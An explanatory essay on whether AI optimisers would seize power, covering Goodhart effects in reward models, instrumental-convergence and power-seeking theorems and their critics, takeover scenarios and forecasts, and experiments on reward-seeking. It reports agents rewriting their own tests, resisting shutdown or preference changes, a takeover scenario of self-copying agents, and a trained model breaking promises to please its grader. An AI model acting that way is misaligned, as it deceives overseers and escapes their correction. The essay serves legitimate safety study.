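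A more intuitive example is Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Suppose a player has spent years building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A very short program could fill every cell at random. The result would almost certainly contain no houses, parks or streets, so dropping to orthogonal value means losing the city. For a player terrified of spiders, a city of giant spiders would be much worse than rubble, but probably only a malicious optimiser would build one.

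Cross and colleagues use "catastrophic" for the worst possible state, which corresponds to the spider city. Marklund and colleagues object that this is the wrong comparison for an AI that harms people only as a side effect. Cutting down a rainforest is a disaster for the animals, but deliberately torturing them would be worse. The new definition fits the worry about indifferent optimisers better. It also replaces the reference point in an early version of Marklund and colleagues' March paper, which was the result of a maximally competent agent pursuing an unrelated goal. They decided that this relied too much on unproven claims about what such an agent would do. Their doubt is a good reason for caution about the March theorem, which assumes that pursuing an unrelated goal is far worse than doing nothing.

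The new definition has limits of its own. It depends on the programming language, since a sufficiently strange language could make an ideal city the simplest state. The claim that simple distributions are bad for people rests on an informal argument about Minecraft, and nobody has proved it for the real world. The definition also averages over uncertainty, so a 10% chance of falling to orthogonal value counts the same as the certain loss of a tenth of the benefits. Most people would not consider these equivalent if orthogonal value meant extinction. Finally, the definition provides a scale but no estimate of where any actual AI would fall on it.

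### Measurements on learned reward models

Developers have measured Goodhart's law in language models. A *reward model*, also called a preference model, learns from people's choices between answers and scores new ones. A language model trained on those scores may learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which is called *reward-model over-optimisation*.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it at OpenAI in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human judge. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The proxy score kept rising, while the score from the stand-in judge rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the judge's score fitted a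 simple curve:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from those of the original model, and a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true score rises from 0.9 at d = 1 to 2.5 at d = 5, then falls to 0.9 at d = 9 and zero at d = 10, the same pattern as in the food example. With larger reward models trained on more comparisons, the true score began to fall only after more optimisation.

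Thomas Kwa and colleagues found in 2024 that the decline depends on how often a reward model makes very large errors. Mild optimisation remains useful if huge overestimates are rare enough, but if they are more common, a language model can get an enormous reward while staying close to its original behaviour and being no more useful than before. In the reward models they measured, huge overestimates seemed to be rare enough. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025 that a low enough average error guarantees a good result, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic training data would still allow a bad one. This fits the railway example, in which a strict enough test excludes every error but the required strictness grows with the number of states.

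Recent evidence from deployed systems is mixed. Sharma and colleagues' test of Anthropic's preference model was reassuring, but choosing the best of 32 answers adds at most 5 bits of optimisation. Coding agents face much stronger pressure, and Marklund and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of agents changing the tests meant to check their code. They also acknowledge that most known cases of such *reward hacking* have been harmless and that developers could usually fix the objective. Over-optimised chatbot answers would hardly count under the November definition, since a bad answer undoes very little of what people have built. The experiments confirm that true value can fall while the proxy rises, but they don't show how far it would fall if the system had power over the world.

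### When a near miss is ruinous

The size of an objective's worst error among the outcomes an optimiser can reach matters more than how often the objective is wrong. A large error is harmless if it concerns an outcome nobody can bring about, or if only a much more thorough search than the optimiser's would find it. The loss is greatest when the error concerns something people can't do without and the optimiser can gain by taking resources away from it.

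Correcting the objective can prevent much of the damage. The March theorem assumes an objective that developers fix in advance, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI should instead keep learning what people want while it acts. In the town, somebody would notice the shortage at 9 units of food and 1 of medicine, and could change the objective before medicine fell to zero. This works only if the damage is gradual enough to notice and the optimiser doesn't prevent people from intervening.

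The kind of objective matters too. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong long-term goals, optimised extremely hard, lead to a world with almost no value. But he denies that developers need to build AI systems with such goals. They could aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. These refusals only have to work in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets, which doesn't require a perfect picture of a good future. Similarly, image classifiers are reliable enough for many uses even though carefully altered pictures can fool them.

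This is probably the best argument that developers have room for error, though Carlsmith admits a weakness in it. A system with even some long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that its refusals don't cover, much as an optimiser finds the spike in a value function. Grace adds that short-term goals give a system less reason to look for such a plan. A player who cares only about winning the current game of timed chess has no use for a plan to acquire resources and invest in getting better at chess.

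Near misses are ruinous when a long-term objective contains a serious error about states the optimiser can reach and people can't correct the error in time, but they are not ruinous in general. A more powerful optimiser can reach more states, so ruin becomes more likely even if the objective stays the same. An objective that has worked well for years in a weak system could therefore fail badly in a stronger one.

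## Whether unfriendly optimisers would take power from people, and could

A powerful optimiser with a badly flawed objective does much less harm if people can switch it off in time. The threat therefore depends on whether such a system would try to stop them, perhaps by seizing whatever they could use against it, and whether it would succeed. Philosophers have argued mostly about the first question, and economists and AI researchers mostly about the second.

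### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Steve Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He presented it at a conference in March 2008 and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so letting that happen would be very bad by its own standard. More computers would help it play, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess. The reasoning doesn't depend on chess, and Omohundro applies it to almost any goal.

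If designers forbid some of this behaviour, Omohundro expects a capable system to treat the ban as one more problem to solve, as it would any barrier between it and its goal. He suggests that a system given a revulsion against changing its own code might build a second machine to do the forbidden computing.

Omohundro also argues that self-improving systems will come to act like consistent maximisers, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could pay for one trip after another and end up where they started. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

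Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. He lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal could lead a machine to seek more resources. A machine that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using resources to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if using more resources had no downside for the machine, it would have no reason to stop.

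Bostrom's list of instrumental goals gets more attention than his qualifications to it. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of possible partners. And an agent among rivals of similar strength may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. Bostrom's clearest examples involve a single superintelligence with no serious opposition, so they already assume that it could take power.

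### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). Suppose, for example, that an AI must choose between letting people shut it down and staying on. Shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the AI choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, there is a three in four chance that its goal favours staying on.

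The theorem doesn't need to assume that the four outcomes are equally likely. It starts from any set of rewards, say 4, 3, 2 and 1, and considers every way of assigning them to the outcomes. Of the 24 ways, shutdown gets the top reward in 6 and one of the other outcomes gets it in 18. The proof takes each assignment in which shutdown has the top reward and swaps that reward with A's, which gives an assignment in which staying on is best. Different assignments always give different results after the swap, so staying on is best in at least as many assignments as shutdown is. Because B and C can also have the top reward, staying on is best in strictly more.

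The general version applies to whole paths through an environment rather than single outcomes. If the paths available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, at least as many assignments of rewards favour the first choice as the second. Shutdown usually leads to no other states, so fewer assignments tend to favour it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost can do nothing more, so most ways of rewarding the game's states favour avoiding the ghosts, including ways unrelated to the usual score.

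The result holds most widely for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that maximises only its reward at the next moment gains nothing by keeping its options open.

The figure of three in four also depends on counting every assignment equally. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that some may be much more likely to arise than others. If developers trained AIs so that being off when asked was the best outcome for 90% of the resulting goals, staying on would be best for only 10%. If training instead rewarded only finished tasks, shutdown might be best for just one goal in 100, and staying on for the other 99. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

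The theorem covers only perfect decision-makers in a finite environment. It shows that they tend to avoid shutdown, but the claim that they would also gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### Gallow: a bias is not a prediction

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the pessimists' assumption that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks what Sia would probably do.

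Gallow first argues that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, if Sia's only desire is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Some people reply that gaining power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so these people are assuming knowledge of Sia's desires that nobody is supposed to have.

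Random desires are equally likely to favour either action in a single decision between two. Gallow finds three biases when decisions have more options or several stages.

The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action leads to a known outcome and another to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Averaging over two outcomes evens out extremes, so the value Sia puts on the second action varies only about 71% as much as the value she puts on the first. The action with the known outcome is therefore more likely to come top of a long list of options, and also more likely to come bottom.

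Sia's second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits her to the first prize. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two outcomes. If she changes them, she gets a third outcome, the first prize with changed desires. If she values all three outcomes independently, she will prefer to keep her desires two times in three.

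The third is towards actions that allow more choices later. If Sia is offered a new prize on each of five days and can take only one, there is a four-in-five chance that she will prefer some later prize to the first, so she will probably wait. The small shutdown case has the same structure, so Gallow's results agree with Turner and colleagues' there. But an action that allows more choices later can also risk her survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to prefer playing, because it can lead to more choices, even though each round has a one-in-six chance of killing her.

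Gallow found no general bias towards resources, technology or greater intelligence. He also warns that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. When asked for a number between one and a billion, people choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Similarly, even if random desires made Sia somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both might remain very improbable.

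Other philosophers have questioned the reasoning behind the list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, the item Gallow found most plausible would come off the list. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal.

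### Thorstad: wanting power and wanting all of it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The first is that power would help many agents achieve their goals, the second is that many agents will therefore pursue some power, and the third is that many will pursue so much that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control. Only the third, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, supports a prediction of catastrophe. Most people want more money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and fewer still want to rule the world. This is partly because they fear failure, but also because most people care about others and find world domination unappealing.

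The usual informal argument for the third claim is that developers will deploy AI systems with the wrong goals, and that these systems will want to take over. Thorstad replies that an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would have a wrong goal but wouldn't overthrow anyone. For the argument to work, the system must either care far too little about human disempowerment or care so much about something else that it would accept human disempowerment to get it.

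Thorstad doesn't think the known failures of training show errors that large. One simulated agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Language models understand instructions and ordinary morality much better than these simple systems did. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

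The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the problem but poor evidence of how a powerful agent would act. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed one of its 2026 tests, a model kept attacking a software project even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that no known failure comes close to the scale needed.

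He makes two further objections to the theorem. One uses Dreamland, a set of harmless states, such as counting various numbers of sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. In the small case, suppose nine of these states replace the single shutdown state, making twelve outcomes in all. If each is equally likely to be best, only three goals in twelve favour staying out of Dreamland. So either designers can make most AIs enter Dreamland and stay there by adding enough harmless states, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are practically the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

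The other objection is that the share of reshuffled rewards favouring an act doesn't show how likely an agent is to choose it. Thorstad, for example, would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If someone reshuffled the values he puts on these four acts in every possible way, three-quarters of the results would favour a crime. But he isn't lucky to be law-abiding, because his upbringing didn't work by shuffling his values. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making him more dangerous.

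This is the most damaging criticism of the theorem as a forecast. We can't infer which goals training produces from the fact that most rearrangements of a goal favour staying switched on. The earlier counting arguments about scheming have the same problem. But the criticism doesn't rule out the danger, because Thorstad's comparison with his own upbringing works only if training instils values about as reliably as a decent childhood does.

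### Replies to the critics

Asking when almost any agent would want power is a better reply than defending the count. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If the wider range includes everything in the narrower one, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the wider range also extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, any agent that cares about outcomes at all will choose the more powerful position, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

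Tarsney also proves that this doesn't cover every choice. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving an even chance of each of the other two. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better in the first position, where it can rule that outcome out, than in the second, where the outcome still has a 20% chance. An agent that only wants to bring about one outcome does better in the second, where it has a 60% chance of success instead of 50%. Neither position is more powerful for every agent, so nobody can predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

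The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better by its own standard, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one in a crowded world where seeking power is risky. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves, partly because aligning AI may not be hard.

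*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow differently. It treats people's ability to override an AI as an obstacle to the AI's goal, whatever that goal is, so its conclusion doesn't depend on which goals AIs are likely to have. It concedes that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction", because it shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

A rough formula shows what the strength depends on. Suppose an AI that tries to take power and fails gets nothing. It then does better by trying if:

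chance of success × (value of having power − cost it sees in disempowering people) > value of cooperating

Suppose an AI values having power at 1, cooperating at 0.9, and failing to take power at 0. If it has no aversion to disempowering people, it should try to take power only if its chance of success is above 90%. An AI with this goal would therefore behave well if it were weak but not if it were much stronger. If an aversion to disempowering people lowers the value of power to 0.8, which is less than the value of cooperating, it shouldn't try even when success is certain.

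Thorstad argues that ordinary training will probably make that penalty large enough. Pessimists doubt it, and add that an AI which wants something on a vast scale might value cooperation at far less than 0.9. Neither side can settle this by reasoning alone, as Gallow says of the whole subject. But the formula does show why an AI's chance of success matters to whether it would want to take power, as well as to whether it could.

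### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one system could outgrow the world

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could become stronger than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky thought it could, perhaps within weeks or even hours. He argued that a modest improvement in design can bring an enormous gain in power, because human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same design, yet only people have transformed the planet. He also argued that an AI could improve the process that improves it, which neither natural selection nor human culture has been able to do directly.

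Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement lets the AI find further improvements worth r times as much. If r is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 leads to a total gain of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2. If r is 0.9, the total is 10. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit unless something outside the process stops it. A small increase in r near 1 can therefore turn an AI that is a useful research assistant into one whose improvement runs away.

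Hanson accepted that growth might speed up dramatically. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every thousand years in the farming era and about every fifteen years in the industrial era, and in a new era it might double within months or even weeks. But no single farm or factory took over the world in the earlier transitions. Britain industrialised first and gained a great deal, but other countries copied its methods. Hanson argued that ability comes mostly from a huge number of small pieces of knowledge, which people trade, imitate and steal. He therefore expected many AI projects to grow together with the wider economy.

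So the disagreement is largely about how fast improvements spread. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's productive capacity and doubles every month while everyone else grows slowly. After 20 months, it matches the rest of the world. If its improvements spread at once and everyone doubles every month, its share stays at a millionth. If a similar project follows six months behind, the leader is always 64 times as large, which might be enough to dominate that rival but not necessarily the world.

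So far, Hanson has predicted the structure of the AI industry more accurately than Yudkowsky. Several companies have systems of roughly equal ability, openly released models follow some months behind, and building a leading system takes vast data centres and a large part of everything people have written. Yudkowsky's predictions about the kind of system have been more accurate. A few general systems now handle tasks from law to mathematics and increasingly help build their successors. Hanson expected a larger role for specialised tools.

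People could lose power even if Hanson is right that no single project pulls ahead, as in the slower scenarios that Critch and Kulveit describe. Hanson expects law and property rights to protect people in such a world, but these protect people only as long as the strongest agents respect them.

### What 2026 shows about outrunning people

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Even if he is right, the agents finished the job far faster than any human team could have.

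Together the agents worked for 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, but the amount of work affects how well people can control the agents as well as how much the agents produce. A supervisor who reviewed each agent-hour in one minute would need more than seven working years to read everything. People can't follow such an effort as it happens without relying on other machines.

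The problem was also unusually well suited to machines. A computer can check a proof, so the agents could try huge numbers of ideas and easily discard the failures. They needed no materials or permission, and they faced no opponent. An AI trying to take over a country would have none of these advantages. It could rehearse parts of the plan in simulations, but a failed attempt in the real world would alert people and might get it shut down.

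AI's role in AI research bears more directly on Yudkowsky's argument. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. But the work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project takes 20.8% of the original time, which makes it about 4.8 times faster. If AI did all of it, the project would run 100 times faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how long some tasks still need people, and Narayanan and the pessimists disagree about how long that will be.

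Much research also depends on slow physical processes. Greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster, and a chip factory takes years to build. An AI might need fewer experiments or run more of them at once, but it couldn't skip them all. However, AI training runs and software tests happen inside data centres, so these limits would slow work on new medicines and weapons more than work on better AI.

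A takeover might not need new factories, because it could use machines and institutions that people have already built, as a coup uses an existing army. Olle Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) summarises a scenario from Christiano in which a group of AI agents gains control of the company that made them and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies take over systems that depend on the internet, and then overthrow the American government.

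The scenario is least plausible where those institutions depend on people. *AI as Normal Technology* stresses that officials, engineers and soldiers can refuse to cooperate. An AI might pay, deceive or threaten them, and many would never know whom they were working for. But until robots could supply its computers with electricity, cooling and spare parts, an AI that killed most people would soon lose the hardware it ran on. This is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would begin with extinction, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could happen at all, since rulers have often forced people to work for them.

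The events of 2026 therefore show that AI can outperform people at large digital tasks whose results are easy to check. They provide much less evidence about whether AI could hold power against determined human opposition, because nobody has seen a system try to do so.

### How likely experts think a takeover is

Christiano gave the most prominent recent estimate in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, and even a president would be as helpless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the American military. He thought many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover, though his definition doesn't require that. He puts the risk over three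 years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

Days later he gave shorter-term figures in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers proceed at full speed without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. The two figures suggest he thinks superintelligence would lead to a takeover roughly 30% of the time, but this is approximate because the 10% allows for some slowing down.

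Christiano worries that people will lose control while AI systems are rapidly improving one another. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his fear that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. In the interview he said that no current method had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He also thinks that slowing down would be painful, because the laboratories' security is too weak to stop a rival country from stealing a powerful system while its makers hold it back. In this case, the leakage Hanson describes makes the world less safe.

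Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than he had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. He wants the laboratories to stop work on better algorithms, and said "they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the proposal as a pause until security and alignment are ready. Commercial interest is a poor explanation of Christiano's view, because an AI company gains nothing obvious from a board member who says this, but his numbers may still be inaccurate.

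Other informed people give much lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question described the cause. People could survive a takeover, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Christiano's, but the gap is too large for definitions to explain.

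People who give low estimates argue that killing everyone is very hard, that predictions of doom have a poor record, and that AI may take a long time to get from the laboratory to real power. Thorstad adds that nobody has given a strong argument that AI systems would want total control. But the superforecasters gave AI only about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. Their low estimates of danger relied partly on expecting slow progress, so that part of their case has failed. Their doubts about whether a capable AI would want to take over, or could, remain untested.

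There is no record of past takeovers to check anyone's figures against, and even Christiano's one-year forecast would be hard to refute. Suppose someone is split evenly between his estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year and an estimate of 1%. If the year passes without superintelligence, their confidence in Christiano's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 40%.

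## Whether trained AI systems behave as optimisers

Forecasts of an AI takeover assume that AI systems pursue goals. The general case for unfriendly optimisers doesn't depend on a machine's internal design, so it can't show whether the AI systems of 2026 pursue goals. Developers train these systems instead of writing goals into them, so they have to run experiments to find out what kind of system they have made. Some experiments suggest that heavily trained models act more like optimisers, while others suggest that their failures are mostly random.

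### Where the optimising happens

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) points out that although developers optimise every AI system for something, the system itself may not be an optimiser.

Training is a form of optimisation, because the learning algorithm searches for network weights that score better. But the resulting network may not do any searching itself. An image classifier, for example, passes each photograph through a fixed series of calculations and outputs a label.

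A network could also learn to search. A chess-playing network, for example, might consider several moves internally, estimate where each would lead and pick the best. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, or learned optimiser. The network's objective could differ from the one that training rewarded. *Inner alignment* is their term for the problem of making the two objectives match.

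Optimisation can also come from the way people use a network. A coding agent is a language model in a loop with tools. It writes a program, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Suppose the model never looks ahead and each attempt has a 1% chance of passing the tests. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The repeated attempts are a search for a program that meets the standard set by the tests. The loop also resists disturbance in Flint's sense, because if someone deletes a file, the tests fail and the agent writes the file again.

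This matters for safety because people can read and change the tests and instructions that contain much of the loop's goal, but nobody can yet reliably find a learned optimiser's goal, which would be somewhere in its weights.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. Many people have inferred that a system trained this way will have reward as its goal. Alex Turner, who also worked on the theorem about staying switched on, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal.

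Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to the action. Those calculations were about rubbish and bins, not the button, so the training gives the robot no particular reason to care about the button. Turner defines a *reward optimiser* as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. AIXI meets this definition because its formula selects actions to maximise reward, but a trained network contains no such formula.

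An obvious objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a red door, training favours a liking for red doors as much as a liking for reward. This happened when developers rewarded the game-playing program for fetching a coin and it learned to go right instead. Similarly, natural selection didn't produce people whose main aim is to have as many descendants as possible.

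The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records a disagreement with the essayist Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some systems, for instance, predict the reward of each available action while they run and choose the action with the highest prediction. Separating learning from acting, as *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* does, resolves part of the dispute. Once training stops, a system with fixed weights only chooses actions, so the training process can optimise reward without the finished system pursuing it.

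Turner's robot starts training with no knowledge of reward, so his argument fits language models badly. Before reinforcement learning starts, they have already learned a great deal from text about rewards, graders and AI training. If a model infers what its grader probably checks, and the resulting answer scores well, training will strengthen that kind of reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system whose main goal is the reward signal itself. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers rewarded a model for increasingly serious kinds of cheating and then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

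### Planning inside networks

The most direct evidence for learned optimisers comes from looking inside networks. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a separate search through future moves. They removed the search and examined how the network alone chose a move. A *probe*, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with one clearly best line. Disrupting the activity for squares where future moves would land did unusual damage to the network's choice of move. The network had apparently learned to look ahead, although nobody had programmed it to.

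Thomas Bush and colleagues found something similar in 2025 in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. They could read the network's planned routes for the boxes from its activity, and when they altered that activity, the network followed a different route.

Language models produce text one piece at a time, but they can choose a later word in advance and write towards it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked a small Claude model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found the word "rabbit" represented inside the network before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

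*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes simulated animals that have to explore, remember where food is and survive in many different arenas. The networks controlling them have no built-in model of the world, but they still developed systematic exploration, a memory of food patches and a form of planning, much as foraging insects and rodents do. The researchers could detect this only with methods borrowed from neuroscience, so a network's score may not reveal that it plans.

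These studies show that training can produce something like search. But planning two moves or one line of verse ahead is much simpler than planning to seize resources. In each case, the planning served the task the network had learned, so the studies found no sign of a separate objective.

### Consistent preferences in language models

A system could have goals even if researchers can't identify any search inside it, so another approach is to test whether its choices are consistent. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and made each model choose the one it preferred. They asked every question in both orders and counted the answers.

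They then looked for a utility function that would account for the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome x gets an average utility, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), for how much that utility fluctuates:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better these averages and variances predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

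The fit improved as models became larger. One sign was a lower rate of cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, like Omohundro's traveller who keeps paying for trips. A model choosing at random would have cyclic preferences in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns among three outcomes are cycles. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. Probes could also read the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

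Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models valued a gamble at closer to the average utility of its possible results. In 20 small scenarios, these models tended to value a situation by what it was likely to lead to. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option that had the highest utility for them more than 60% of the time.

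Some of the preferences were troubling. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to having their preferences reversed in future, one of the tendencies on Bostrom's list. But they mostly disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion.

A consistent ranking is weaker evidence of a goal than it may appear. A film critic can rank 500 films without contradiction and never try to influence which ones get made. Human writing contains fairly consistent values, so a model that had learned to reproduce them would pass most of these tests. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that different large models have similar preferences because they share training data. Their method can also make confusion look like indifference. They present each pair of outcomes in both orders, so a model that always picked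 the first option would choose each outcome half the time.

Researchers changed a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions. This is reassuring because the model's stated preference against such changes did not prevent them. The experiments support the claim that large models evaluate outcomes consistently, but the models only stated preferences and never had to give anything up to act on them.

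### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, examined whether models acted as people intended or as the *grader*, the automated program that scores answers in training, would reward. The two usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers had to separate them.

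To test whether a model follows its grader or its developer, the researchers gave two copies of it opposite beliefs about what each prefers. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos, which stated that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained the other copy on documents stating the reverse. If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader prefers, they are following the grader, and if both use the style the leadership is said to prefer, they are doing what the developer wants.

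Teaching the model only what the grader prefers doesn't work, because a model that learns the grader likes single quotation marks may conclude that everyone does and use them to be helpful. Stating the preference in the instructions doesn't work well either, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but had trouble with the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

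A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late version was honest depended almost entirely on what it predicted would score well. It would probably have appeared more honest than the early version in an honesty test that it identified as a test.

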